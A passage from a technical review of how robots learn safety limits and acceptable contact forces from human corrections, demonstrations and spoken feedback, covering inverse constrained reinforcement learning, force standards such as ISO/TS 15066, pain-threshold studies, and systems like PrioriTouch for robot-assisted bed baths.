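The limits in the two games had 20 coefficients each, and the theory does not explain why about 16 corrections were enough. With 20 coefficients, each correction is guaranteed to remove at least 5 per cent of the remaining hypothesis space, so 16 corrections are guaranteed to remove only 56 per cent of the original space. In the drone game, each coefficient could lie anywhere between −80 and 100. Even if any guess within 10 of the true coefficients were good enough, the upper bound on the number of corrections needed would be about 1,200.

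People needed far fewer corrections because the robot only had to behave acceptably on the flights it actually made, without finding the whole limit. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it always approached the top edge, and people corrected it there. When Xie and colleagues plotted the average learned limit, it matched only the top edge of the gate. They acknowledge that a drone with this limit would fail if its target were below the gate, and they suggest training with more varied targets. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar result when learning weights, as the robot's motion became right well before the weights did.

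The pouring task is the only one in which people touched the robot, and it suggests that the method can work with real physical corrections. It took fewer corrections, perhaps because people can judge a robot's motion better in front of them than on a screen. Xie and colleagues also suspect that pouring allows more leeway than passing through a slot. Everyone had already played the games, which may have helped too.

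A trial counted as successful if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink. Water that missed the sink did not count against the robot, so the success rate does not show how often the robot kept to a limit on spilling. The results show that people can teach a robot useful limits with directional corrections. None of the three tasks had a comparison condition, so the results do not show that this works better than also using the strength of a push.

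### Surviving a wrong correction

Xie and colleagues name mistaken corrections as the main reason for failed trials. In one trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start of a drone flight and could not get the drone back on course. In theory, the method tolerates mistakes because only the average correction has to point the right way. In the games, however, the robot updated its limit as soon as it detected a correction, so it had little to average.

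The problem affects any method that learns by cutting away possible answers, because a wrong push makes the robot discard the right answer permanently. A robot that learns by Bayes' rule would only consider the right answer less probable after a wrong push, and later pushes could make it more probable again.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy, though for comparisons and rewards instead of pushes and limits. The robot collects answers in batches and keeps every candidate reward that agrees with enough of the answers in each batch. If it expects at most two wrong answers in a batch of ten, it keeps every candidate that agrees with at least eight. As long as no batch contains more errors than expected, the robot never discards the right reward.

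They tested this with simulated people who gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. In a task where a simulated figure learns to walk, a perfect reward gave a score of 473. With 30 per cent of the answers wrong, the voting method scored 417 and a standard method for learning from comparisons scored 277. Both did well when no answers were wrong. They gave the robot the true error rate in these tests, but a separate test suggested that setting the rate somewhat too high does little harm, while setting it to zero does a lot.

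Using votes for pushes would slow the robot's response, since it would have to wait for a whole batch before changing its limit. People needed fewer than seven corrections on average to teach the pouring robot, so a batch of ten would often not have filled. Smaller batches would shorten the wait, but a single mistake would make up a larger share of each one. For corrections, the 2024 article proposes loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious pushes first, and leaves both ideas to future work.

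### Other ways to learn limits from feedback

The 2024 article describes its method as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to learn safety constraints from human feedback, but that claim is too broad. One of the methods Xie and colleagues used for comparison adapts 2023 work by Poletti and colleagues, which learns constraints from people who stop a robot. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) also cites the work by Poletti and colleagues, along with a 2022 method by Lindner and colleagues for learning constraints from preferences and a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues on safe learning through human intervention.

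Limits can also be learned from comparisons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a constraint together from people's comparisons, and a method by Papadimitriou and Brown that infers constraints from comparisons between demonstrations. Safe RLHF needs separate labels for how well the task went and how safe it was. The cutting method for corrections avoids these labels only because the designer supplies the task cost.

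The conclusion of the 2024 article claims more narrowly that the method is the first certifiable one for learning safety constraints online from human feedback. This is more plausible, because the combination of learning during the motion and a bound on the number of corrections seems to be new. Other researchers have since used language for the same purpose. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) proposes using models that interpret images and text to turn what people say into new constraints while the robot is working.

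Stopping a robot requires less of people than correcting it, because they don't have to show which way it should go. In Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The robot records its state at that moment and treats any state close enough to a recorded one as suspect.

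To decide how close to a recorded state counts as suspect, the method measures the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 recorded states and a target of catching at least 90 per cent of future failures, the simplest version uses the 24th smallest of these distances as the threshold. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the limit, but only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. In simulation, switching to a backup mode when the plan came near a suspect state reduced a quadcopter's collisions from 52 to 14 per cent of flights.

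Unlike the cutting method, this one needs examples of the robot going wrong, so Feldman and colleagues used simulated flights before testing the result on a real quadcopter. One of them watched 100 of these flights and stopped 52, some because the quadcopter passed too close above a table and others because it went through a ladder instead of around it.

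## Learning a limit from demonstrations

Unlike a correction, a good demonstration shows a robot what a person will accept without showing what they won't. Suppose a caregiver demonstrates four times how to wipe a patient's arm, with peak contact forces of 3, 5, 6 and 4 newtons. The robot can conclude that 6 newtons is allowed, but not that 7 is forbidden, since the caregiver may have had no reason to press harder.

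The robot can learn more if it can compare the demonstrations with the alternatives the caregiver didn't use. Suppose a faster way to do the task needed 9 newtons, and the caregiver never used it. That is evidence of a limit below 9 newtons if the caregiver wanted to be fast and had noticed the faster way. Otherwise, the caregiver could have given the same four demonstrations without having any limit in mind.

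Most methods for learning limits from demonstrations rely on this kind of inference, so they need to be given the reward in advance, which is what inverse reinforcement learning is meant to find.

### Cheaper trajectories that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that a demonstration is the best allowed way to do a task, as measured by a known objective. Any trajectory that scores better on that objective and that the robot could physically follow must therefore break a limit. The designer has to supply the objective, a model of how the system moves, the range of its controls, and the start and goal of each task.

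The robot first generates cheaper trajectories by making random changes to a demonstration and keeping those that still reach the goal at a lower cost. It then divides the space of possible situations into cells and gives each cell z a mark O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The marks have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

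Every cell that a demonstration passes through is allowed, and every trajectory that scores better on the task than the demonstration passes through at least one forbidden cell. A standard solver marks each cell as allowed or forbidden in a way that fits all the trajectories. A cell is certainly forbidden if no solution remains when the robot marks that cell as allowed.

In the wiping example, each cell could be a 1-newton range of force. The demonstrations show that forces up to 6 newtons are allowed. The faster trajectory passes through 7, 8 and 9 newtons, so at least one of these is forbidden, but the robot can't determine which. If the designer adds the rule that any force above a forbidden one is also forbidden, the robot can at least conclude that 9 is forbidden. Without such an ordering, Chou and colleagues change a small part of a demonstration at a time. If changing a single point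 makes the trajectory better by the task's objective, the new point must be forbidden.

One example of the method uses a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are about 33.5 million possible sets of forbidden cells on this grid. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the trajectories that were more efficient than the demonstrations reduced them to 3. The robot could never tell which of the last three was correct, because no task had a more efficient route through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

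Chou and colleagues also proved that a robot can be certain only about the outer layer of a forbidden region, no deeper than the robot can travel in one time step. A trajectory that goes deeper also crosses this layer, and crossing it is enough to explain why nobody took that trajectory. This matters little for a force limit, because the designer already knows that more force is worse.

People rarely find the best trajectory, so one with a slightly lower cost than theirs may still be acceptable. In a test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly forbidden only if its cost was below 90 per cent of that of the person's route. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that it was forbidden fell steadily to zero. Under this rule, if wiping the arm took 10 seconds, a more forceful way that took 8 would certainly be forbidden, and one that took 9.5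 would have a 50 per cent chance of being forbidden. The learned region was less accurate in this test than in any of their others.

### Finding the most probable limits

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probability throughout. They extend the Bradley-Terry model from two trajectories to all those that the limits allow. The designer supplies the reward, a model of the surroundings without the limits, and a list of candidate limits. If a set of limits C allows all the demonstrations, their probability is

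$$P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) = \prod_{\xi} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where the product runs over the demonstrations and Z(C) adds up e^R for every trajectory that C allows. If C forbids even one demonstration, the probability is zero.

Suppose there are two ways to wipe the arm. The gentle way takes 11 seconds and 6 newtons, the forceful way takes 10 seconds and 9 newtons, and the reward is minus the time in seconds. Without a limit, the caregiver has a 27 per cent chance of choosing the gentle way, and a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing it four times in a row. With a limit of 8 newtons, the caregiver can only choose the gentle way. The limit makes four gentle demonstrations about 190 times more likely.

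However, the formula is biased towards forbidding things. If both ways took 11 seconds, the caregiver would have a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the gentle one four times in a row. A limit forbidding the other way would still make the demonstrations 16 times more probable, even though the caregiver lost no time by being gentle. Scobee and Sastry point out that with no restriction on the candidates, the most probable answer is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

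To avoid this, they start with no limits and add them one at a time. At each step they choose the candidate that rules out the most probable behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. They stop when the next limit would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a set amount.

They tested this on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, then divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares that were free. Stopping later would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more free squares.

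The method also depends on every demonstration staying within the true limits, because it never adds a limit that a demonstration breaks. If the caregiver once slipped and pressed with 10 newtons, the robot could never learn a limit of 8 newtons.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A list of candidate limits becomes unmanageable for a robot with many joints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network, ζ, which gives each combination of situation and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The designer still supplies the reward, but a simulator in which the robot can practise takes the place of an explicit model. The method alternates between two steps:

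1. In the simulator, the robot learns to earn as much reward as it can within the current limit.
2. The network changes its values by comparing the robot's behaviour with the person's.

The second step follows the gradient

$$\nabla L = \text{mean over demonstrations of } \nabla \log \zeta \;-\; \text{mean over the robot's trajectories of } \nabla \log \zeta$$

The first term raises ζ for what the person did, and the second lowers it for what the robot did. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. If the robot presses with 9 newtons to save time and the caregiver never did, ζ for 9 newtons falls, and the robot has to find another way in the next round. An extra term pushes all values of ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

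Anwar and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot not to walk backwards past a certain point. The limit also worked for a different simulated robot and for a copy of the first one with two legs disabled. Limits from two simpler methods forbade so much that these new robots earned less reward than robots trained with no limit. One of those methods had done as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original robot.

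Researchers have since developed many variants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises 18 main algorithms, including versions for unpredictable surroundings and incomplete demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same alternation to train filters that keep a robot out of danger. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) balance caution against trajectories that earn more reward but may include unsafe steps, so their robot learns something closer to a trade-off than to a limit.

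Practising in a simulator means breaking the limit repeatedly, and it is hard to build a simulator that responds to touch as a patient would. Offline methods learn from recordings instead, but they also need recordings of behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs neither simulator practice nor unsafe recordings, though it still assumes a known reward. The method learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, makes small random changes to the person's actions and predicts the results. It treats changes that would have earned more reward as examples of forbidden behaviour.

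This method uses the 2018 idea but replaces the known model with a learned one. Zhang and colleagues proved that the inference is correct if the demonstrations are the best possible and the predictions are exact. Neither condition is likely to hold in practice, so they treat the generated examples as approximate evidence.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region their method learned had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. ICSDICE, an offline method that had extra recordings to learn from, scored 0.425. Each method's forbidden region was set as the 15 per cent of positions it rated most dangerous, so the score measures whether the region was in the right place, but not whether the method could estimate its size.

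They also tested five simulated robots with more complicated movements. With ICSDICE, the robots broke the limit in an average of 82 to 170 of every 1,000 time steps, depending on the robot. The new method reduced this by 34.6 to 96.8 per cent, but the remaining violations would matter if the limit protected a person.

The force example is simpler because the designer knows what kind of limit to look for and lacks only the number. Zhang and colleagues also tested this case, using one demonstration per robot. For two simulated robots that had to stay above a position of −3, the method estimated limits of −2.98 and −2.05. The second estimate is too strict by almost one unit, an error the researchers link to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

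### Keeping a belief over limits

The methods so far return a single limit, even when several fit the demonstrations. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over all the possible limits and updates it by Bayes' rule. The designer has to supply the starting distribution as well as the reward.

Suppose the caregiver's limit is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 newtons, each equally probable at first, and the caregiver chooses between the same gentle and forceful ways as before:

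| Possible limit | At first | After one gentle choice | After four gentle choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| 7 N | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| 8 N | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| 9 N | 20% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 N | 20% | 8% | 0.2% |

The robot soon becomes confident that the limit is below 9 newtons. But it can't learn from these demonstrations whether the limit is 6, 7 or 8, however many it sees, because all three limits forbid the forceful way and allow the gentle one. It would need to see a task in which the faster way takes 7 or 8 newtons.

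*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier Bayesian methods that approximate such a belief and return its mean as the learned limit. Reducing the belief to its mean loses much of the benefit of having it. The mean in the last column is 7 newtons, and a robot that pressed that hard would have about a one in three chance of exceeding the caregiver's limit. If the robot kept to 6 newtons until it had seen more demonstrations, it would lose a little time at most.

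### Building a safe set when rewards are unknown

A designer often doesn't know what the demonstrators wanted. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) works even if each demonstrator has a different, unknown reward, as long as they all always obey the same limits. The designer has to supply the features, and each limit has to be a cap on a weighted sum of the features' average values.

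If two demonstrations satisfy such a cap, so does any blend of them. The robot can therefore safely use any behaviour π whose average features are a blend of those in the k demonstrations:

$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Here f lists the average features, and λ_i is demonstration i's share of the blend. With two features, the allowed values fill the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the demonstrations.

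If the average forces in four demonstrations were 3, 5, 6 and 4 newtons, the robot could use any average from 3 to 6. It would avoid both 2 and 7 newtons, because the task might have a minimum force as well as a maximum. Lindner and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe. Their method therefore keeps the robot within what people have demonstrated and doesn't try to find the limit itself.

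A cap on average force does not protect a patient from a brief hard press, since a robot could press with 2 newtons half the time and 10 newtons the other half. The designer could add a feature for the share of time spent above 6 newtons. This share is zero in all four original demonstrations, so it is also zero in every blend of them.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 100 random versions of a grid of 100 cells, some of which the robot could visit only a limited number of times. The method always produced safe behavior, which none of the three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. In a driving simulation, it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, it sometimes found no plan within the safe set, and the car stopped before the intersection. A computer generated all the demonstrations, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people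 occasionally break their own limits.

### Telling a limit from a penalty

A caregiver who presses gently may have a limit on force or may just dislike using it. Suppose each newton is as bad to them as half a second of delay. The forceful way saves 1 second but adds 3 newtons, which are as bad as 1.5 seconds of delay, so they usually choose the gentle way. A robot that assumes they care only about speed would wrongly infer a limit.

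Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how general this ambiguity is for limits on averages. If people's choices are slightly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the behaviour that is best for a reward r under a limit on a cost ψ is also the best behaviour, with no limit at all, for the reward

$$r - \xi \psi$$

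for some penalty weight ξ. Any number of demonstrations of one task, in the same surroundings, therefore fit a limit and a penalty equally well.

The equivalence can fail when there is no randomness. Suppose the average force may not exceed 6 newtons, and the caregiver can press with 3 newtons or, to finish sooner, with 9. The best allowed behaviour is to use each force half the time. A penalty can make the two options equally good, but then pressing with 9 newtons every time scores just as well, even though it breaks the limit. Lindner and colleagues proved that for some problems, every reward that fits the demonstrations also permits unsafe behaviour.

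Even when a penalty fits, the right ξ depends on the task, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the combined reward may not carry over to new surroundings or new limits. This happened in Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, where penalties learned from left and right turns led to substantially more violations when the car had to go straight, probably because the penalties were no longer the right size.

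*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and limits fit the same demonstrations, so researchers usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of limits that explains the behavior the reward doesn't. If the assumed reward is wrong, the learned limits are distorted to compensate. Similarly, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that, given imperfect demonstrations, its method would learn different limits that make them look optimal. A slow, cautious caregiver could therefore teach the robot too strict a limit.

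To separate a limit from a penalty, the robot needs to see choices with different stakes. Suppose it observes three:

| Forces to choose from | Time saved by pressing harder | Choice | Penalty per newton that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N or 5 N | 0.6 s | 5 N | Less than 0.2 s |
| 6 N or 9 N | 1 s | 6 N | More than 0.33 s |
| 6 N or 9 N | 60 s | 6 N | More than 20 s |

If the caregiver chooses consistently, the first two choices rule out a constant penalty per newton. A penalty that grows with force could still explain them, but the third choice means it would have to grow at least a hundredfold between low and high forces. No set of choices can exclude every possible penalty, but a steep enough penalty would make the robot behave as it would with a limit.

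A designer can collect such data on purpose. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for finding where another demonstration would be most informative. For the caregiver, that might be a task that can be done faster with 7 newtons of force. Most earlier methods ran only in simulation, but this one also ran on a real seven-joint arm.

People can also rank demonstrations that differ in how badly they break a limit. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) learn from ranked groups of demonstrations, so people don't have to compare every pair. If the caregiver ranked a wipe at 7 newtons well below a slower wipe at 6, the robot would have direct evidence about a force that good demonstrations never reach. But somebody would first have to press with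 7 newtons, perhaps on a dummy arm.

When two agents handle the same object, one agent's response can reveal the other's limits. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a robot's limits from demonstrations with a partner. With two mobile arms, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, where zero means every limit is right. With two arms on fixed bases, observing both partners roughly halved the error compared with observing only the limited one. A patient who pulls away from a caregiver's hand might provide similar evidence.

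Other researchers are trying to make demonstrations easier to collect. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) presents a method for learning a task's limits from visual demonstrations. The method suits position limits, but a camera does not measure contact force, so a robot also needs a force sensor to learn a force limit.

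## Learning how much force is acceptable

When someone corrects a robot that is touching a patient, two forces act on the arm. The person applies a correction force to change what the robot is doing, and the patient's body exerts a contact force where the arm touches it. A robot has to learn about contact force to become gentle, but the methods that learn from pushes use the correction force.

### Correction force and contact force

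The force needed to correct a robot depends heavily on how stiff the robot is set to be. At a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, holding the arm 1 centimetre off its path takes 30 newtons. At 300 newtons per metre, it takes 3 newtons, though the person may want the same change. Under the original update rule, the stiffer robot would change its weights about ten times as much, unless its designer also adjusted the number that converts force into a bend in the path.

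The strength of a push is also poor evidence of how hard the robot may press. Suppose a robot washes a patient's stomach and presses on it with 10 newtons, because a spring of 200 newtons per metre pulls the arm towards a point 5 centimetres below the skin. The patient lifts the arm with 4 newtons and holds it there, which leaves about 6 newtons on the stomach. If that is comfortable, the robot should record 6 newtons as the acceptable force. If the robot had been pressing with 16 newtons, the patient would have had to lift with 10 to be equally comfortable.

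To find that number, the robot has to measure the two forces separately, which many arms cannot do. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) estimate outside forces from the torques at the arm's joints, and they note that this estimate cannot distinguish a person's push from contact with the surroundings. If a caregiver pushes the arm down with 12 newtons while the patient's body pushes it up with 8, the estimate is the net force, 4 newtons downwards. Touch-sensitive skin on the arm helps because it measures the location and strength of each contact.

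Even with the right sensors, a robot can learn gentleness from a push only if the features or limits it can learn include force. A robot whose only features are height above the bed and path length will respond to a patient's push by learning to keep its arm higher. It will then press harder on a larger patient and may not reach a smaller one. If peak contact force were a feature, the robot could use the same push to change the weight it gives to force. If the robot could learn a force limit, it could use the push to tighten that limit, as in the cutting method of Xie and colleagues, provided the person pushed before the robot exceeded the limit.

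### What the safety standards allow

Factories already use fixed force limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets one for each region of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists the values. They apply to clamping, when the robot traps a body part. The limit is twice as high for a brief impact on a body part that can move away, except on the head and face.

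Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, measured where pain begins. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For clamping with a blunt object, an experimenter slowly pressed a foam disc 3 centimetres wide against the skin until the person felt slight pain and stopped the test with a switch. The forces below are in newtons:

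| Place on the body | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Average onset of pain | Limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 32 | 40 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 65 | 80 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 43 | 60 |
| Forearm | 160 | 83 | 100 |
| Palm | 140 | 118 | 150 |
| Thigh | 220 | 119 | 140 |

According to DGUV, the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of very slight injuries. The limit for the abdomen, which was never meant to measure comfort, is more than two and a half times the average force at which pain began.

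Behrens and colleagues set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would feel slight pain at those forces. Their limit for the abdomen looks like a mistake. They describe their limits as suited to a group that is 70 per cent men, but their fitted model gives about 53 newtons for such a group, 62 for men alone and 36 for women alone.

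Individuals differ even more. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, pain at the most sensitive place began at an average of 23.7 newtons, with a standard deviation of 16.7. No single threshold can suit people who differ this much, which is a good reason to learn thresholds for each person.

The area of contact matters too, so ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure. The limit for the abdomen is 140 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 100 newtons is within that limit when spread over 1 square centimetre, but exceeds it when spread over half a square centimetre. A robot that has learned how hard it may press with a sponge therefore shouldn't press equally hard with the edge of a bracket.

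ISO (2025) has since moved most of these requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The limits for clamping and impact are in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The standard would not cover a robot that bathes people anyway, because its scope excludes healthcare, household products and aids for people with physical impairments. Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, which addresses physical contact with people. In mid-2026, the final draft of a new edition was in ISO's approval phase.

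### Comfort thresholds in PrioriTouch

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns how much force a person accepts on each part of the body. In its main example, a bed bath, the robot may have to reach across the patient's body to wipe the upper arm, so that its own arm rests on the stomach and touches the shoulder. Reducing the force in one place can increase it in another.

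Each body part b has a comfort threshold, f^max(b), which is the largest contact force the person accepts there. A touch-sensitive skin measures the actual force, f(b). The robot has one objective for each body part it touches, which is to keep the excess

$$\max\big(0,\; f(b) - f^{\max}(b)\big)$$

at zero. It also has the objective of following the path it was given for the sponge.

PrioriTouch learns the order in which the robot should satisfy these objectives. This ranking differs from the kind people give when they compare trajectories, because no one has to watch two baths and choose the better one. The path comes from someone who steered the robot by remote control beforehand.

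A controller then applies the order strictly. It can move the arm in any way to meet the first objective, but it can pursue the second only with movements that don't disturb the first, and so on down the list. On an arm with seven joints, holding the sponge at an exact position and angle leaves only one free movement, a swing of the elbow. If following the path ranks above easing pressure on the stomach, the robot can use only that swing to ease the pressure. With the order reversed, the sponge may drift off its path.

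When objectives conflict in PrioriTouch, the robot will exceed the comfort threshold of a body part low on the list to satisfy an objective higher up, so these thresholds are not strict limits.

#### Starting values

The robot needs thresholds before it first touches anyone. Madan and colleagues calculate them as

$$f^{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{\text{pain}}(b) \times S_r$$

where f^pain(b) is the pain limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues and S_r is a sensitivity ratio, taken from a survey. The survey asked 98 people, aged 32 to 77, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch. They chose from 37 regions, for practical help, for emergencies and for sympathy. About half reported a disability. S_r is the number of times people chose a region divided by the number for the most popular region.

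People chose the arms and hands most often and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. If they had chosen the abdomen half as often as the most popular region, its ratio would be 0.5. With the clamping limit of 60 newtons, the starting threshold would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 newtons.

This is less cautious than it looks, because the model fitted by Behrens and colleagues predicts that 21 newtons on the abdomen would cause slight pain in nearly 40 per cent of women and about 10 per cent of men. The true percentages are probably lower, since a padded robot arm spreads the force over a larger area than their disc did.

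The ratio also doesn't measure how much force people tolerate. The survey showed people a sketch of a soft, inflated helper robot, and nobody was touched. Someone may be glad to have a robot hold their arm but still want it to hold lightly. The formula gives a sensible order of body parts, but its force values are only a first guess that feedback should correct.

#### From a complaint to a new order

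People give this feedback in words, and the robot converts each remark into a body part and one of four requests: much less force, slightly less, slightly more or much more. For example, it converts "My stomach hurts a bit" into a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. Spoken feedback suits the task because many people who need a bed bath could not push the robot's arm away.

After a complaint, the robot goes through five steps:

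1. It records the remark, changes the threshold for that body part and notes the positions and forces at that moment.
2. It moves its arm away from the person to a safe position.
3. It sets up the same situation in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and the person based on an overhead camera.
4. It tries different orders of the objectives in the simulation until it settles on one that works.
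5. It returns to the person and continues with the new order.

The simulation matters because the robot can only learn by trying orders of objectives that may turn out badly. Moving one objective up the list leaves less freedom for those below it, which could suddenly increase the force elsewhere on the body.

With seven body parts there are 5,040 possible orders, too many to try them all. The robot builds the list one place at a time instead, which takes 28 evaluations. For each place it chooses the body part with the highest score:

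$$\text{score} = \hat\theta \cdot z + \alpha \sqrt{z^{\top} A^{-1} z}$$

Here z describes the situation, including the force on each body part, the distance from the path and the places already filled. The first term is the reward the robot expects, given what it has learned so far, θ̂. The second is a bonus for situations in which it has little experience, recorded in the matrix A, and α sets the size of the bonus. An order earns more reward if it puts the body part the person complained about near the top, and loses reward for every force above a threshold. (As printed, the algorithm gives all the remaining body parts the same score, because neither θ̂ nor z depends on which one the robot is considering. A working version needs separate weights for each, as in the standard method it extends.)

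The person has to wait while this happens. The simulated trials took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved.

### How well PrioriTouch worked

In simulated bed baths with three users, PrioriTouch exceeded comfort thresholds significantly less often than two simpler methods. One kept body parts in a fixed order based on the survey. The other moved body parts up the list when the force on them went over the threshold, starting with the worst. Making the simulated copy of the scene less accurate increased the feedback needed by only 12 per cent.

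Madan and colleagues then tried the robot on eight people without visible mobility limitations. It wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs, once with PrioriTouch and once with the rule that reacts to the worst excess. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch. This result is encouraging, but if nobody had a real preference, at least seven would choose the same method about 7 per cent of the time.

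The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, make the result harder to interpret. Comfort averaged 4.82 with PrioriTouch and 4.65 with the simpler rule, and perceived safety averaged 4.65 and 4.59. Both scores were close to the maximum with either method, so there was little room for improvement. The largest difference was in how well the robot did the task, which averaged 3.06 with PrioriTouch and 2.53 with the simpler rule. Participants may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it cleaned better. The ratings also can't show whether the learned thresholds matched what each person would accept.

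Another study compared having people describe how they felt with having them tell the robot how many newtons to add or remove. Eleven people aged 21 to 28 tried both while a robot arm rested on their right arm or lower abdomen. An experimenter secretly stood in for the robot's software. Ten of the eleven preferred describing their feelings, and they found it significantly less demanding, hurried and irritating. Madan and colleagues accept that descriptions are less precise. This probably matters little, because few people know what 5 newtons feels like on their stomach, and a wrong number would mislead the robot more than a vague complaint.

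None of these tests involved people who need help with bathing. Someone with reduced feeling in the legs may not complain about a force that would hurt other people, so a robot that treats silence as approval would be least reliable with some of the patients who most need careful handling.

### Force in demonstrations

People can also show a robot how much force to use, as long as something measures it. In *Feel the Force*, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a touch sensor on the thumb of a glove. A person wearing the glove picks up an egg or a piece of soft bread normally, while two cameras track the hand. A neural network learns from 30 such demonstrations per task to predict where the hand goes next and how hard it grips.

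The robot has the same kind of sensor on one finger of its gripper. At each step it compares the measured force F with the predicted force F̂ and changes how far the gripper closes by

$$\Delta g = k\,(\hat F - F)$$

where k is a small constant. It repeats this until the two forces nearly match and only then makes its next movement. The robot copies the person's force and works out its own finger position, which is useful because a gripper and a hand deform an object differently.

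Adeniji and colleagues ran 15 trials of each task:

| Task | Glove, robot predicts force | Glove, gripper only opens or closes | Remote control, robot predicts force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put soft bread on a plate | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Take one cup from a stack | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Put an egg in a pot | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a bag of crisps on a plate | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The full method succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, or 77 per cent. The robot in the middle column also received the force readings but could only open or close its gripper, and it crushed the bread, the eggs and the crisps. Demonstrations given by remote control worked much less well than those given with the glove, partly because the recorded forces were less reliable. When someone held down or pressed on the bag of crisps during the task, the full method succeeded in 10 of 15 trials, the same as without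 interference.

Like other good demonstrations, these show an acceptable force but not the maximum. An egg may survive twice the grip that people normally use. Copying the demonstrations is safe as long as the robot follows the prediction closely, but they don't show how much harder it may squeeze if the egg begins to slip. The sensor also combines pressing and sideways forces into one number. The difference would matter on skin, since rubbing can hurt when gentle pressure doesn't.

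Hand guiding is a less promising source of force data. In Johannsmeier and Narang's system, a person guides an arm by hand to teach it assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer. In a test with one trained operator, hand guiding reduced the number of times the operator had to step in during training by 34 to 64 per cent, compared with steering the arm with a 3D mouse under the same controller. The robot did not learn how hard to press, because its learned policy receives no force readings.

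The system did press less hard in one test, but because of better control, not because it had learned how much force people accept. The arm moved towards a hard surface and was supposed to stop when it measured 10 newtons. The force peaked at 22.5 newtons, compared with 33.9 for a version of the controller that lacked some of its corrections for the arm's motion.

### Measuring gentleness

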